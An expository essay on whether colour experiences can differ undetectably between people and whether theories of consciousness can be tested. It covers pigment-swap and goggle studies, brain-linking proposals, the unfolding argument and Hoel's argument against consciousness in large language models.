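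Nida-Rümelin argues that a philosophical theory should not rule out as incoherent a hypothesis that colour scientists take seriously, and her argument doesn't require such men to exist. Followers of Wittgenstein rule the hypothesis out if they hold that tomatoes look red to anyone who uses "red" correctly. Functionalists also rule it out if the man's state when he looks at grass has the effects that seeing green has in other people.

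A functionalist could reply that a cone containing the G pigment is by definition a G-cone, so the man's cones are all normal and grass looks green to him. Nida-Rümelin answers with the case of an adult whose pigments swap places. According to colour science, he would report a dramatic change in how things look, but under the functionalist's definition nothing has changed. She adds that, under this definition, the same state of the same nerve channel would produce a sensation of red in one man and of green in another, although the men differ only in their eyes and their brains have no information about the difference.

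Whether anyone has pseudonormal vision is a separate question. In an exchange with Nida-Rümelin, Ross (1999) noted in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion* that her argument depends heavily on how vision scientists describe the condition. Ross also pointed out that, although science allows for exchanged pigments, nobody knew of anyone who had them.

Later biology makes the inversion less likely. Nida-Rümelin assumed that an R-cone with the wrong pigment keeps its usual connections to the brain. Many vision scientists now think that the two kinds of cone differ little except in their pigment, and that the nervous system learns which cells respond to which light. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues gave a gene for a missing pigment to adult squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind from birth, and the monkeys began to pass tests they had always failed. If an adult brain can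 use a new pigment, a boy's developing brain could probably adapt to exchanged pigments, and tomatoes would look red to him.

Either way, pseudonormal vision doesn't support the idea that experiences can differ undetectably. An examination of the man's genes or retina would reveal his condition, and a physicalist can explain his experience of green by the state of his nerves. This is Locke's case with the difference in the organs specified. However, the examiner infers the man's experience from the state of a nerve channel rather than comparing it directly with someone else's, and the inference assumes that the same state feels the same in everyone.

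### Reading a colour from other people's brains

Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture*, tested whether colours affect different brains in the same way. Scientists could already tell from a brain scan which colour a person was looking at if they had first scanned that person looking at colours. Bannert and Bartels tried to identify the colour using only other people's responses to colour.

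*Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment with fifteen participants. They first watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across their field of view, which showed where each brain responds to different parts of the scene. A computer used these scans to line the brains up with one another. The participants then watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness. After training on some participants' responses to colour, the computer predicted what another participant was seeing, and it was right more often than chance.

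It could do this because everyone's brain has a similar layout of colour preferences across its map of the visual field. For example, some areas near the centre of gaze respond more to yellow, and areas further out respond more to red or green. Bartels and Bannert suspect that some functional or evolutionary pressure keeps the layout uniform, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025).

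The evidence is limited. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way?* notes that all 15 people had normal colour vision, and that a scanner that averages over millimetres of tissue may miss how individual neurons respond. The experimenters also left out blue.

The result supports Papineau's premise that normal brains respond to tomatoes in similar ways, but it doesn't show that similar responses feel similar. Bannert told Dolan that the way brain processes are linked to experience "may still differ wildly across people". Someone could accept every scan and still believe in hidden swaps, but they couldn't be a physicalist unless they thought the relevant difference lay in details the scanner can't detect.

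The method could also help in studying pseudonormal vision. If exchanged pigments reversed a pseudonormal man's red-green channel, a computer trained on other people's brain responses should classify his response to red rings as a response to green ones. If his brain had adjusted to the pigments, the computer should classify the response correctly.

### Living with rotated colours

Palmer thought the most promising way to learn about experience was to change something in one person and ask what was different. In *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum* (2015), Grush, Jaswal and colleagues made such a change without surgery. They attached a video camera and a pair of goggles to a bicycle helmet, and a laptop shifted every colour a third of the way round the colour circle before the wearer saw it. Red things looked blue, blue things green and green things red. Rick Grush wore the equipment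 for several hours a day for a week. His fellow researcher Justin Knoepfler wore it continuously for six days, sleeping in a blindfold and showering in the dark.

Grush and Knoepfler wore goggles that shifted colours, to find out whether tomatoes would eventually look red again. Some theorists expected this, because they hold that seeing red is knowing how a surface's appearance will change as one moves or the light changes, and a person can relearn that. Part of the prediction came true, as colours became stable again within days. At first, switching on an office light had changed the colour of everything in the room, and a wooden block had changed colour as Grush turned it in his hand. When Knoepfler took off the goggles, he had lost this stability for normal colours and spent several minutes flicking a light switch in amazement. But tomatoes and stop signs looked blue to both men for as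 long as they wore the goggles.

The wearers also learned to pick up the right block when asked for "the green block", though it still felt like translating. Ann reaches much the same point some time after her overnight swap. Late in the six days, Knoepfler twice panicked because everything looked normal and he thought the equipment had stopped working. He checked by looking at his hand. It was purplish, as it should have been with the colours rotated, but purple hands no longer felt strange to him.

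Dennett could find support in this. A person's sense that things look normal was a poor guide to whether their colours had changed back, and some of Knoepfler's other reactions were shifting too. Most people see a grey picture of a banana as slightly yellow, and have to tint it slightly blue before they call it grey. Knoepfler's tints for familiar objects averaged 3.5% before the experiment and about 0.5% after it, though he had not seen some of the objects while he wore the goggles. If how a colour looks consists only of such reactions, he was partway back to seeing red tomatoes. A believer in qualia will point out that he could still tell purple from pink when he paid attention.

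The clearest measure of how the two men's reactions changed came from their ratings of pictures of dishes, which the researchers expressed in standard deviations from each man's average. Ratings of dishes they had liked fell from 1.06 above the average to 2.06 below it when the colours rotated, and recovered to 0.41 below by the end. Knoepfler wrote that spinach looked "a glossy, poisonous red". These results bear on an argument, summarised in an abstract on a Simon Fraser University page, that a colour swap between people would be detectable because the feelings attached to colours would be swapped too. Red salad did disgust the two men, but about half of the lost appeal came back within a week. Someone born with rotated colours would probably not object to red salad, so feelings of this kind would not reveal the swap.

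In *An investigation of perceptual experience in hue-rotated Altered Reality*, Konakanchi, Bosten and colleagues (2025) used a commercial headset to rotate the colours that two people saw during four hours of everyday activities. Before and after, the participants adjusted a light until it looked pure yellow or pure blue. Their settings hardly changed, which suggests that people don't adapt to rotated colours, at least within four hours. The researchers call the results preliminary because there were only two participants and both knew the purpose of the experiment.

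Each wearer in these studies compared only their own experiences, judging how a tomato looked now against their memory of how it had looked before. Someone who holds the Frege–Schlick view can therefore accept every result and still deny that Grush's red is either like or unlike Knoepfler's.

### Joining two brains

To compare two people's experiences without relying on what they say, someone would have to connect their brains. Schlick had dismissed the idea in 1932, and Dennett used the machine from *Brainstorm* to argue that nobody would know which way round to plug in the cable. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein were more hopeful. In a 1997 paper, they imagined a colour-blind scientist studying someone with normal colour vision. Descriptions can't convey red to the scientist, so a surgeon runs a bundle of nerve fibres from the colour-processing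 part of the other person's brain to the same part of the scientist's, bypassing the eyes and speech. The scientist might then see red for the first time.

Ramachandran and Hirstein concluded that experience seems private because people have to translate it into words, and that a cable of neurons between two brains would remove the need for translation. The corpus callosum is such a cable, and it already carries visual information between the two halves of a single brain. If the proposal worked, it would disprove the claim that nobody can know what an experience is like without having had it by the usual route. It is less clear that it would settle whether two people experience red the same way. If a colour-blind scientist were connected to another person's brain, the scientist's own brain would still have to turn the electrical impulses from the cable into an experience. Even if the scientist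 saw red, a sceptic could say that the other person's brain turns the same impulses into green.

Hirstein tried to answer this in his book *Mindmelding* (2012). He argued that a conscious experience of colour takes place towards the back of the brain, while the processes that make someone a subject, such as attending, judging and deciding, depend on the front. In a normal brain, fibres connect the two. Nobody has attempted it, but a surgeon could in principle connect the front of Ann's brain to the back of Ben's. Ann would then attend to Ben's experience where it occurs, without her own brain having to make a copy. If Hirstein is right about where experience happens, this would be a direct comparison, and Ann could say whether a tomato looks the same to Ben as it does to her. A sceptic would have to deny his theory of the brain, for example by holding that an experience doesn't exist until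 the front of the brain takes it up, in which case Ann would be having her own experience rather than Ben's.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan come closest to a natural case of two people sharing experiences. They were born in Canada in 2006 with their heads fused, and a bridge of tissue connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most signals from the senses to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Susan Dominus reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that when a doctor covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light at the other, electrodes on the first girl's scalp picked up a response. Relatives said that one twin could name a toy that only the other could see. Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana didn't, and Tatiana sometimes tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue while Krista was eating it.

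Most public information about the twins comes from family, doctors and journalists, not from controlled experiments. If the reports are accurate, each girl has some nonverbal access to what the other senses. Schlick imagined a similar case in 1936, in which a person sees whenever his friend's eyes are open. Dennett's objection to the *Brainstorm* machine has less force here because nobody had to decide which way to connect the twins' brains.

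The twins react differently to the same ketchup, but we can't tell from the reports whether it tastes the same to both and only one likes it, or whether it tastes different to each. Dennett raised the same question with his coffee tasters. Because the bridge joins the twins' thalami, it probably carries signals on their way to the cortex. If experience arises in the cortex, Tatiana would be using Krista's tongue and eyes as extra sense organs, and her own brain would produce whatever she tastes and sees.

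That would still be enough to test Locke's version of the swap, in which the difference lies in the sense organs. Tatiana could look at a violet through her own eyes and then through Krista's, and say whether the colour changed. The test would not detect a difference that arose in Krista's cortex, so it could not rule one out.

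## 2011 to 2026: whether theories of consciousness can be falsified

Hirstein's plan for joining two brains depends on the claim that a colour experience occurs towards the back of the brain, whether or not the front uses it. Neuroscientists disagree about this. According to the Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, a person experiences a red apple when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. According to global workspace theory, the person experiences it only when they have *access* to information about the apple, meaning that the information spreads through the brain and can guide speech, memory and action. In 2011 the psychologist Michael Cohen and Dennett argued that no experiment could support a theory like Lamme's.

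Cohen and Dennett imagined a patient whose colour-processing area has been surgically disconnected from the rest of the brain. When the patient looks at a red apple, the area responds as it did before the operation, with all the feedback that Lamme's theory requires, but the patient says that the apple has no colour. If Lamme's theory is right, the patient still experiences red. They asked what evidence could show this, since the patient denies it and recordings from the area show only the activity whose significance is in dispute. They concluded that theories which separate experience from access lie outside science. This is the scientific version of the testability premise, and it leaves open whether the patient experiences red.

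### Block's evidence that experience outruns access

Block holds that people experience more than they can report or think about at one time. His best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. In other trials, Sperling sounded a tone just after the letters vanished, and its pitch indicated which row to name. People could name about three of the four letters in whichever row he chose. Since they couldn't know the row in advance, they must have retained about three letters from each, or nine in all.

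Block thinks that people experience the shapes of nearly all the letters but can hold only about four in the memory they use for reports. Cohen and Dennett thought that people experience a few letters distinctly and have a general impression of others, which the brain stores unconsciously until the tone selects some of them. Both accounts predict the same answers, as the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts did for the coloured spots.

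Block therefore asks which account better fits what neuroscientists know about the brain. If the unreported letters produce the same kind of activity in visual areas as clearly reported experiences do, and the limit of four comes from other areas that hold information for use, his account explains why the two capacities differ. But Dennett and Kinsbourne's objection to "property K" applies here too, because scientists can learn which activity goes with experience only from cases that people report.

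If Block is right, Sperling's subjects experienced letters that they didn't access but could have, since they could have named the letters in any row he chose. The patient with the isolated colour area could never access the supposed experience of red. Block's evidence therefore bears on such a patient only indirectly, by suggesting that experience and access depend on different processes in the brain.

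### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, attacked Lamme's theory in a different way, along with integrated information theory (IIT). IIT assigns a system a number, φ, that measures how far its parts affect one another as a whole, and identifies consciousness with having a φ above zero. In a *feedforward* network, signals pass in one direction only, and φ is zero. In a *recurrent* network some signals loop back, and φ is above zero. So both theories imply that recurrent systems can be conscious and feedforward ones can't. The argument has four premises:

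1. Science relies on physical measurements, and research on consciousness relies on measurements that depend on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. If two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, no experiment can distinguish them except by measuring their internal workings.
4. Brain activity can't serve as a sign of consciousness in advance, because scientists are trying to find out how the two are related.

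Supporters of IIT must then either accept that the feedforward twin of a conscious system is conscious, in which case their theory is false, or deny it without any possible evidence, in which case the theory is outside science.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) presents two networks small enough to check by hand. The recurrent one has four on–off units. At each step, a unit should be on if an odd number of the other three were on and off otherwise, and it follows this rule 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the unit. After two steps the influence of units 2, 3 and 4 cancels out, and unit 1 is back in its original state about 58% of the time. The feedforward network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. After two steps, unit 3 matches the original state of unit 1 if both copies were right or both were wrong, which has a probability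 of 0.697² + 0.303², also about 58%. Setting unit 1 and reading the output two steps later therefore gives the same odds in both networks, but φ is 0.28 bits in the recurrent one and 0 in the chain.

These two networks match only at that delay, and their outputs differ after one step or three. But for any recurrent network of *n* units and any number of steps *T*, a feedforward network with *n*(*T* + 1) units can reproduce the state that the recurrent network reaches after *T* steps. For four units and 100 steps, that means 404 units.

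Doerig and colleagues also imagine surgeons replacing a person's recurrent sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still says they enjoy the sound of the rain. This is like Chalmers's replacement of neurons with chips, but the implant copies only the areas' output, not how their parts interact.

Studies have found that estimates of φ are high in people who are awake and low in people in a coma. Doerig and colleagues explain this without identifying φ with consciousness. Feedforward networks usually need many more neurons to do the same job as networks with feedback, so a brain that has to fit inside a skull will use feedback. On this view, φ may be useful for detecting consciousness in patients even though a being without feedback could be conscious.

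Unlike a person and their zombie twin, the two networks differ physically, so a physicalist can accept that one is conscious and the other is not, and that the difference never shows in behaviour. Doerig and colleagues think that functionalist theories avoid the problem. A feedforward network could also make information available to many processes by copying it from layer to layer, so global workspace theory could count both networks as conscious.

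### Whether first-person evidence can help

Supporters of IIT already accepted that networks with the same behaviour could differ in consciousness. Larissa Albantakis, one of the theory's developers, and Giulio Tononi, its originator, had published examples. They regard such differences as a consequence of the theory, because they think consciousness depends on a system's causal structure rather than its behaviour.

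Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, accused Doerig and colleagues of assuming functionalism or behaviourism. According to a blog post, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they accept the premise about indistinguishable systems except when it is applied to consciousness itself, and build their theory on conscious experience. They also think it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being when comparing one with an unknown system. In a related 2020 reply, the philosopher Niccolò Negro contrasted theories that start from experience with theories that start from what an outside observer can measure.

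It is hard to see how a first-person test could settle the matter. If Ann receives the implant, the rest of her brain will get the same signals as before, so she will report no change whether or not her experience has changed. Chalmers would likewise report no change if surgeons replaced his neurons with chips.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answered that science can measure first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relations between them. They also argued that integrated information theory (IIT) undermines itself. It starts from features of experience that its supporters know about and report, but it also implies that a feedforward network could make the same reports as a conscious system without being conscious. In that case, consciousness would have no effect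 on reports, and nobody could trust reports of experience.

The last argument resembles Shoemaker's argument against absent qualia, and Block's answer to Shoemaker applies here too. A network without feedback could produce the same words, but it doesn't follow that feedback does nothing in a brain that has it. The feedback loops in Ann's brain may make her say that she hears rain. Herzog and colleagues have a stronger point about evidence, since a listener couldn't tell from Ann's words alone which kind of network had produced them.

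Usher, Negro and colleagues, in *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023), object that the unfolding argument would make functionalist theories unscientific as well, since a system that behaves as a person does might have quite different inner states. They propose that researchers test theories on human beings first, using behaviour, brain measurements and people's own experience, and leave very different systems until later. This drops the fourth premise, because brain activity would also count as evidence.

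### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2020) extended the unfolding argument to challenge nearly every theory of consciousness. They distinguish a theory's *prediction*, the experience it assigns to someone based on internal data such as a brain scan, from the *inference*, the experience scientists attribute to that person based on reports or behaviour. A prediction can be tested only by comparing it with an inference. If a theory predicts from a scan that someone is seeing a cat, but the person reports seeing a dog, the mismatch counts against the theory.

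Suppose engineers build a recurrent and a feedforward network that both print "I see red" when someone shines a red light at them. Compare a theory that goes by structure, like IIT, with a theory that goes only by output:

| | Recurrent network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "I see red" | "I see red" |
| Inference from the output | Sees red | Sees red |
| Prediction from structure | Sees red | Sees nothing |
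| Prediction from output | Sees red | Sees red |

Suppose a feedforward network and a recurrent network both print "I see red", and a theory based on structure predicts that only the recurrent one sees red. Because the outputs are the same, scientists must infer the same thing about both networks. If they infer that both see red, the theory is wrong about the feedforward network, and if they infer that neither does, it is wrong about the recurrent one. If engineers can build such a pair for every possible output, there is a mismatch for every output. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference is wrong or the theory is already false. They assume only that the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, and that the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same.

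A theory that predicts experience from a system's output can't be falsified. Its prediction and the scientists' inference come from the same data, so they agree in every possible experiment. Kleiner and Hoel think this is arguably true of global workspace theory if the theory counts whatever is available for report as conscious. So global workspace theory, which Doerig and colleagues had spared from their criticism, may be untestable.

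Other sciences avoid the dilemma because they can separately measure both things that a theory relates. To test a theory of temperature, a physicist can measure the motion of molecules and also read a thermometer. In consciousness research, the brain scan and the subject's report both come from the physical system, and no instrument measures the experience separately.

The conclusion that a structural theory is "already falsified" also assumes that the same words are equally good evidence of experience whatever produces them. Someone who accepts IIT can say that "I see red" is good evidence when Ann says it and poor evidence when a feedforward network prints it. The mismatch in the table then comes from a mistaken inference about one network, and the inferences about people can still be right.

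Kleiner and Hoel reject relying only on human reports. They say it would mean that the behaviour of other animals carries no information, even if a complex animal acted as if in pain when a theory implied that it felt none. They add that the problem could arise within human brains, if experimenters found a way to change the internal data without changing the reports. These are good reasons to consider more than human evidence. But scientists could give reports and behaviour more weight the more their source resembles us, as Putnam did when he compared X-worlders' brains with those of humans in pain. An octopus's behaviour would then be some evidence, and the answers of a network built to copy ours would be much weaker evidence.

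### Hoel's argument about language models

In December 2025, Hoel used the dilemma in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel 2026) to argue that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not conscious. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A deployed language model doesn't change as people use it. The same text always produces the same probabilities for the next word.
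2. So a very wide feedforward network with one hidden layer could reproduce its outputs almost exactly. So could a lookup table, which is a list of every possible input with the output for each.
3. A lookup table has almost no inner workings. A theory on which it is conscious could go only by its outputs, so it would be untestable.
4. A testable theory on which the language model is conscious must therefore depend on something that the model has and the table lacks.
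5. But engineers could remove this feature and keep the outputs the same. The prediction would change and the inference would not, so the theory would be false.
6. So no theory that is both testable and unfalsified implies that the model is conscious.
7. Untestable theories of consciousness are false, so the model isn't conscious.

Hoel extends step 5 to functionalist theories by replacing a program with the shortest program that does the same task. Such a program exists for any task a computer can do. If a theory's verdicts on the two programs differ, there is a mismatch. If its verdicts are always the same, they depend only on the task and not on how the original program works.

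Step 7 goes beyond the scientific version of the testability premise, since a theory can be untestable and true. Hoel presents the step as an assumption and says that people who reject it can read the conclusion as a claim about which theories are available. The conclusion is then much weaker. It means that no informative theory could show a language model to be conscious, which McClelland, who is agnostic about conscious machines, could accept.

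Step 5 also has a weakness. Hoel holds that the lookup table isn't conscious, so anyone who infers consciousness from its outputs is mistaken. A theory that counts the language model as conscious and the table as unconscious is right about the table, so the mismatch between its prediction and that inference isn't evidence against it. Hoel can answer that the outputs are still the only evidence about either system, so nothing supports this theory over one on which neither is conscious. That answer relies on the evidential version, which doesn't show that the model lacks consciousness.

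Critics have published several objections online. *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* says that Hoel's argument assumes illusionism and interactionist dualism are false. Illusionists would resist the argument because they think a theory of why people claim to be conscious leaves nothing out, whereas Hoel thinks such theories are at high risk of being untestable. *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, by the same critic, adds that Hoel never defines consciousness.

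*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* includes the objection that nobody could build the table. A rough calculation supports this. A model that recognises 50,000 different pieces of text has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible inputs 100 pieces long, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Kleiner and Hoel's framework covers systems that could in principle take part in an experiment. Whether the table qualifies depends on whether "in principle" means allowed by the laws of nature or only describable without contradiction. Carnap and Schlick disagreed about the same question.

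Hoel thinks people may escape the argument because they learn continually. Each experience changes the brain, so a fixed table can't substitute for a person. A table could list every possible history along with every input, but Hoel replies that such a table would need the person's whole past as input, so it wouldn't be a substitute in the same experiment. He treats the text of a conversation, which a language model receives again with each new message, as external memory of this kind. He admits that he hasn't ruled out a learning system that could substitute for a person. If one could exist, theories based on learning would face the same dilemma as the others.

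The argument doesn't apply to a model that keeps learning after its release. In a footnote to *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) concedes that engineers can now add a minimal form of such learning and so invalidate the proof. He proposes instead that they design systems to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply. He also objects to theories that go only by behaviour because people who are dreaming or completely paralysed can be conscious while doing very little. This is a better objection than untestability, but if dreamers' later reports are evidence against these theories, then the theories are testable.

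### The 2025 test of two theories

Meanwhile, supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory had agreed to test their theories against each other. With a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, they settled the experiments and predictions in advance, including which results would count against each theory. The consortium published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw one of a few target pictures. The researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

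Both theories passed some tests and failed others:

- **IIT:** Its supporters expected areas at the back of the brain to stay active for as long as a picture was visible, and they did. They also expected these areas to stay synchronised with one another throughout, and the researchers found no such lasting synchrony.
- **Global workspace theory:** Its supporters expected the front of the brain to carry information about what people saw. It carried information about the kind of picture but little about other visible features, such as which way a face was turned. They also expected a burst of activity there when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, and the second was mostly missing.

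These failures suggest that experiments can bear on such theories, at least for human beings. But the researchers didn't measure φ, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain. IIT's supporters used a further assumption to link φ to lasting synchrony, and they could give up that assumption instead of the theory, as Quine's point about testing allows.

Every picture was easy to see, so the researchers could assume that people saw what was on the screen. Kleiner and Hoel describe this as a normal way to infer an experience without asking for a report each time. The results show which brain activity goes with these assumed experiences, but they don't test whether people's private experiences differ or exist. If red looked to Ann the way green looks to Ben, or if one participant felt nothing, neither theory's predictions would have changed unless the participants' brains also differed.

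Researchers disagree about why the collaboration settled so little. In *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) think this was partly because the theories set out to explain different things. Hoel thinks the outcome shows that researchers should work out which theories are testable before running experiments, and writes that he knows of no theory that experiments have ruled out. In 2023, after the collaboration announced its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

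### Recent versions of the rule

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi use the need for a test to guide research. They think a theory that addresses only how physical systems give rise to experience is unlikely to be testable, because outside observers can rarely verify whether a system experiences anything. They still require every theory to address that question. This is a mild form of the scientific version, since they treat an untestable question as real.

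Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *The New Tractatus Program*, apply the premise more directly. Their rule is that if no specified, physically possible procedure can distinguish two claims about someone's consciousness, there is currently no scientific basis for treating the claims as different. They say this doesn't deny that the person experiences something, so it too is the scientific version. They also compare the rule to the boundary Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* draws between sense and pseudo-questions, which suggests the meaning version, but nothing in their argument supports the comparison.

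A physicalist can accept their account of privacy, in which an experience is private when other systems have only weak or indirect physical links to the processes involved. Stronger links would make it less private. The Hogan twins, whose brains are joined by a bridge of tissue, may have a link that other people lack.

Sienicki and Sienicki refer to *specified* procedures because they think nobody can know in advance that no future procedure will distinguish two states. So their rule can change its verdict as technology improves. "Ann's colours are swapped relative to Ben's" and "Ann's colours match Ben's" might count as the same scientific claim today and as different claims once surgeons knew how to connect two brains. This makes sense as a rule about what scientists are entitled to assert at a given time, but not as a rule about whether the colours are swapped, because that would already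 be true or false before anyone designed the operation.
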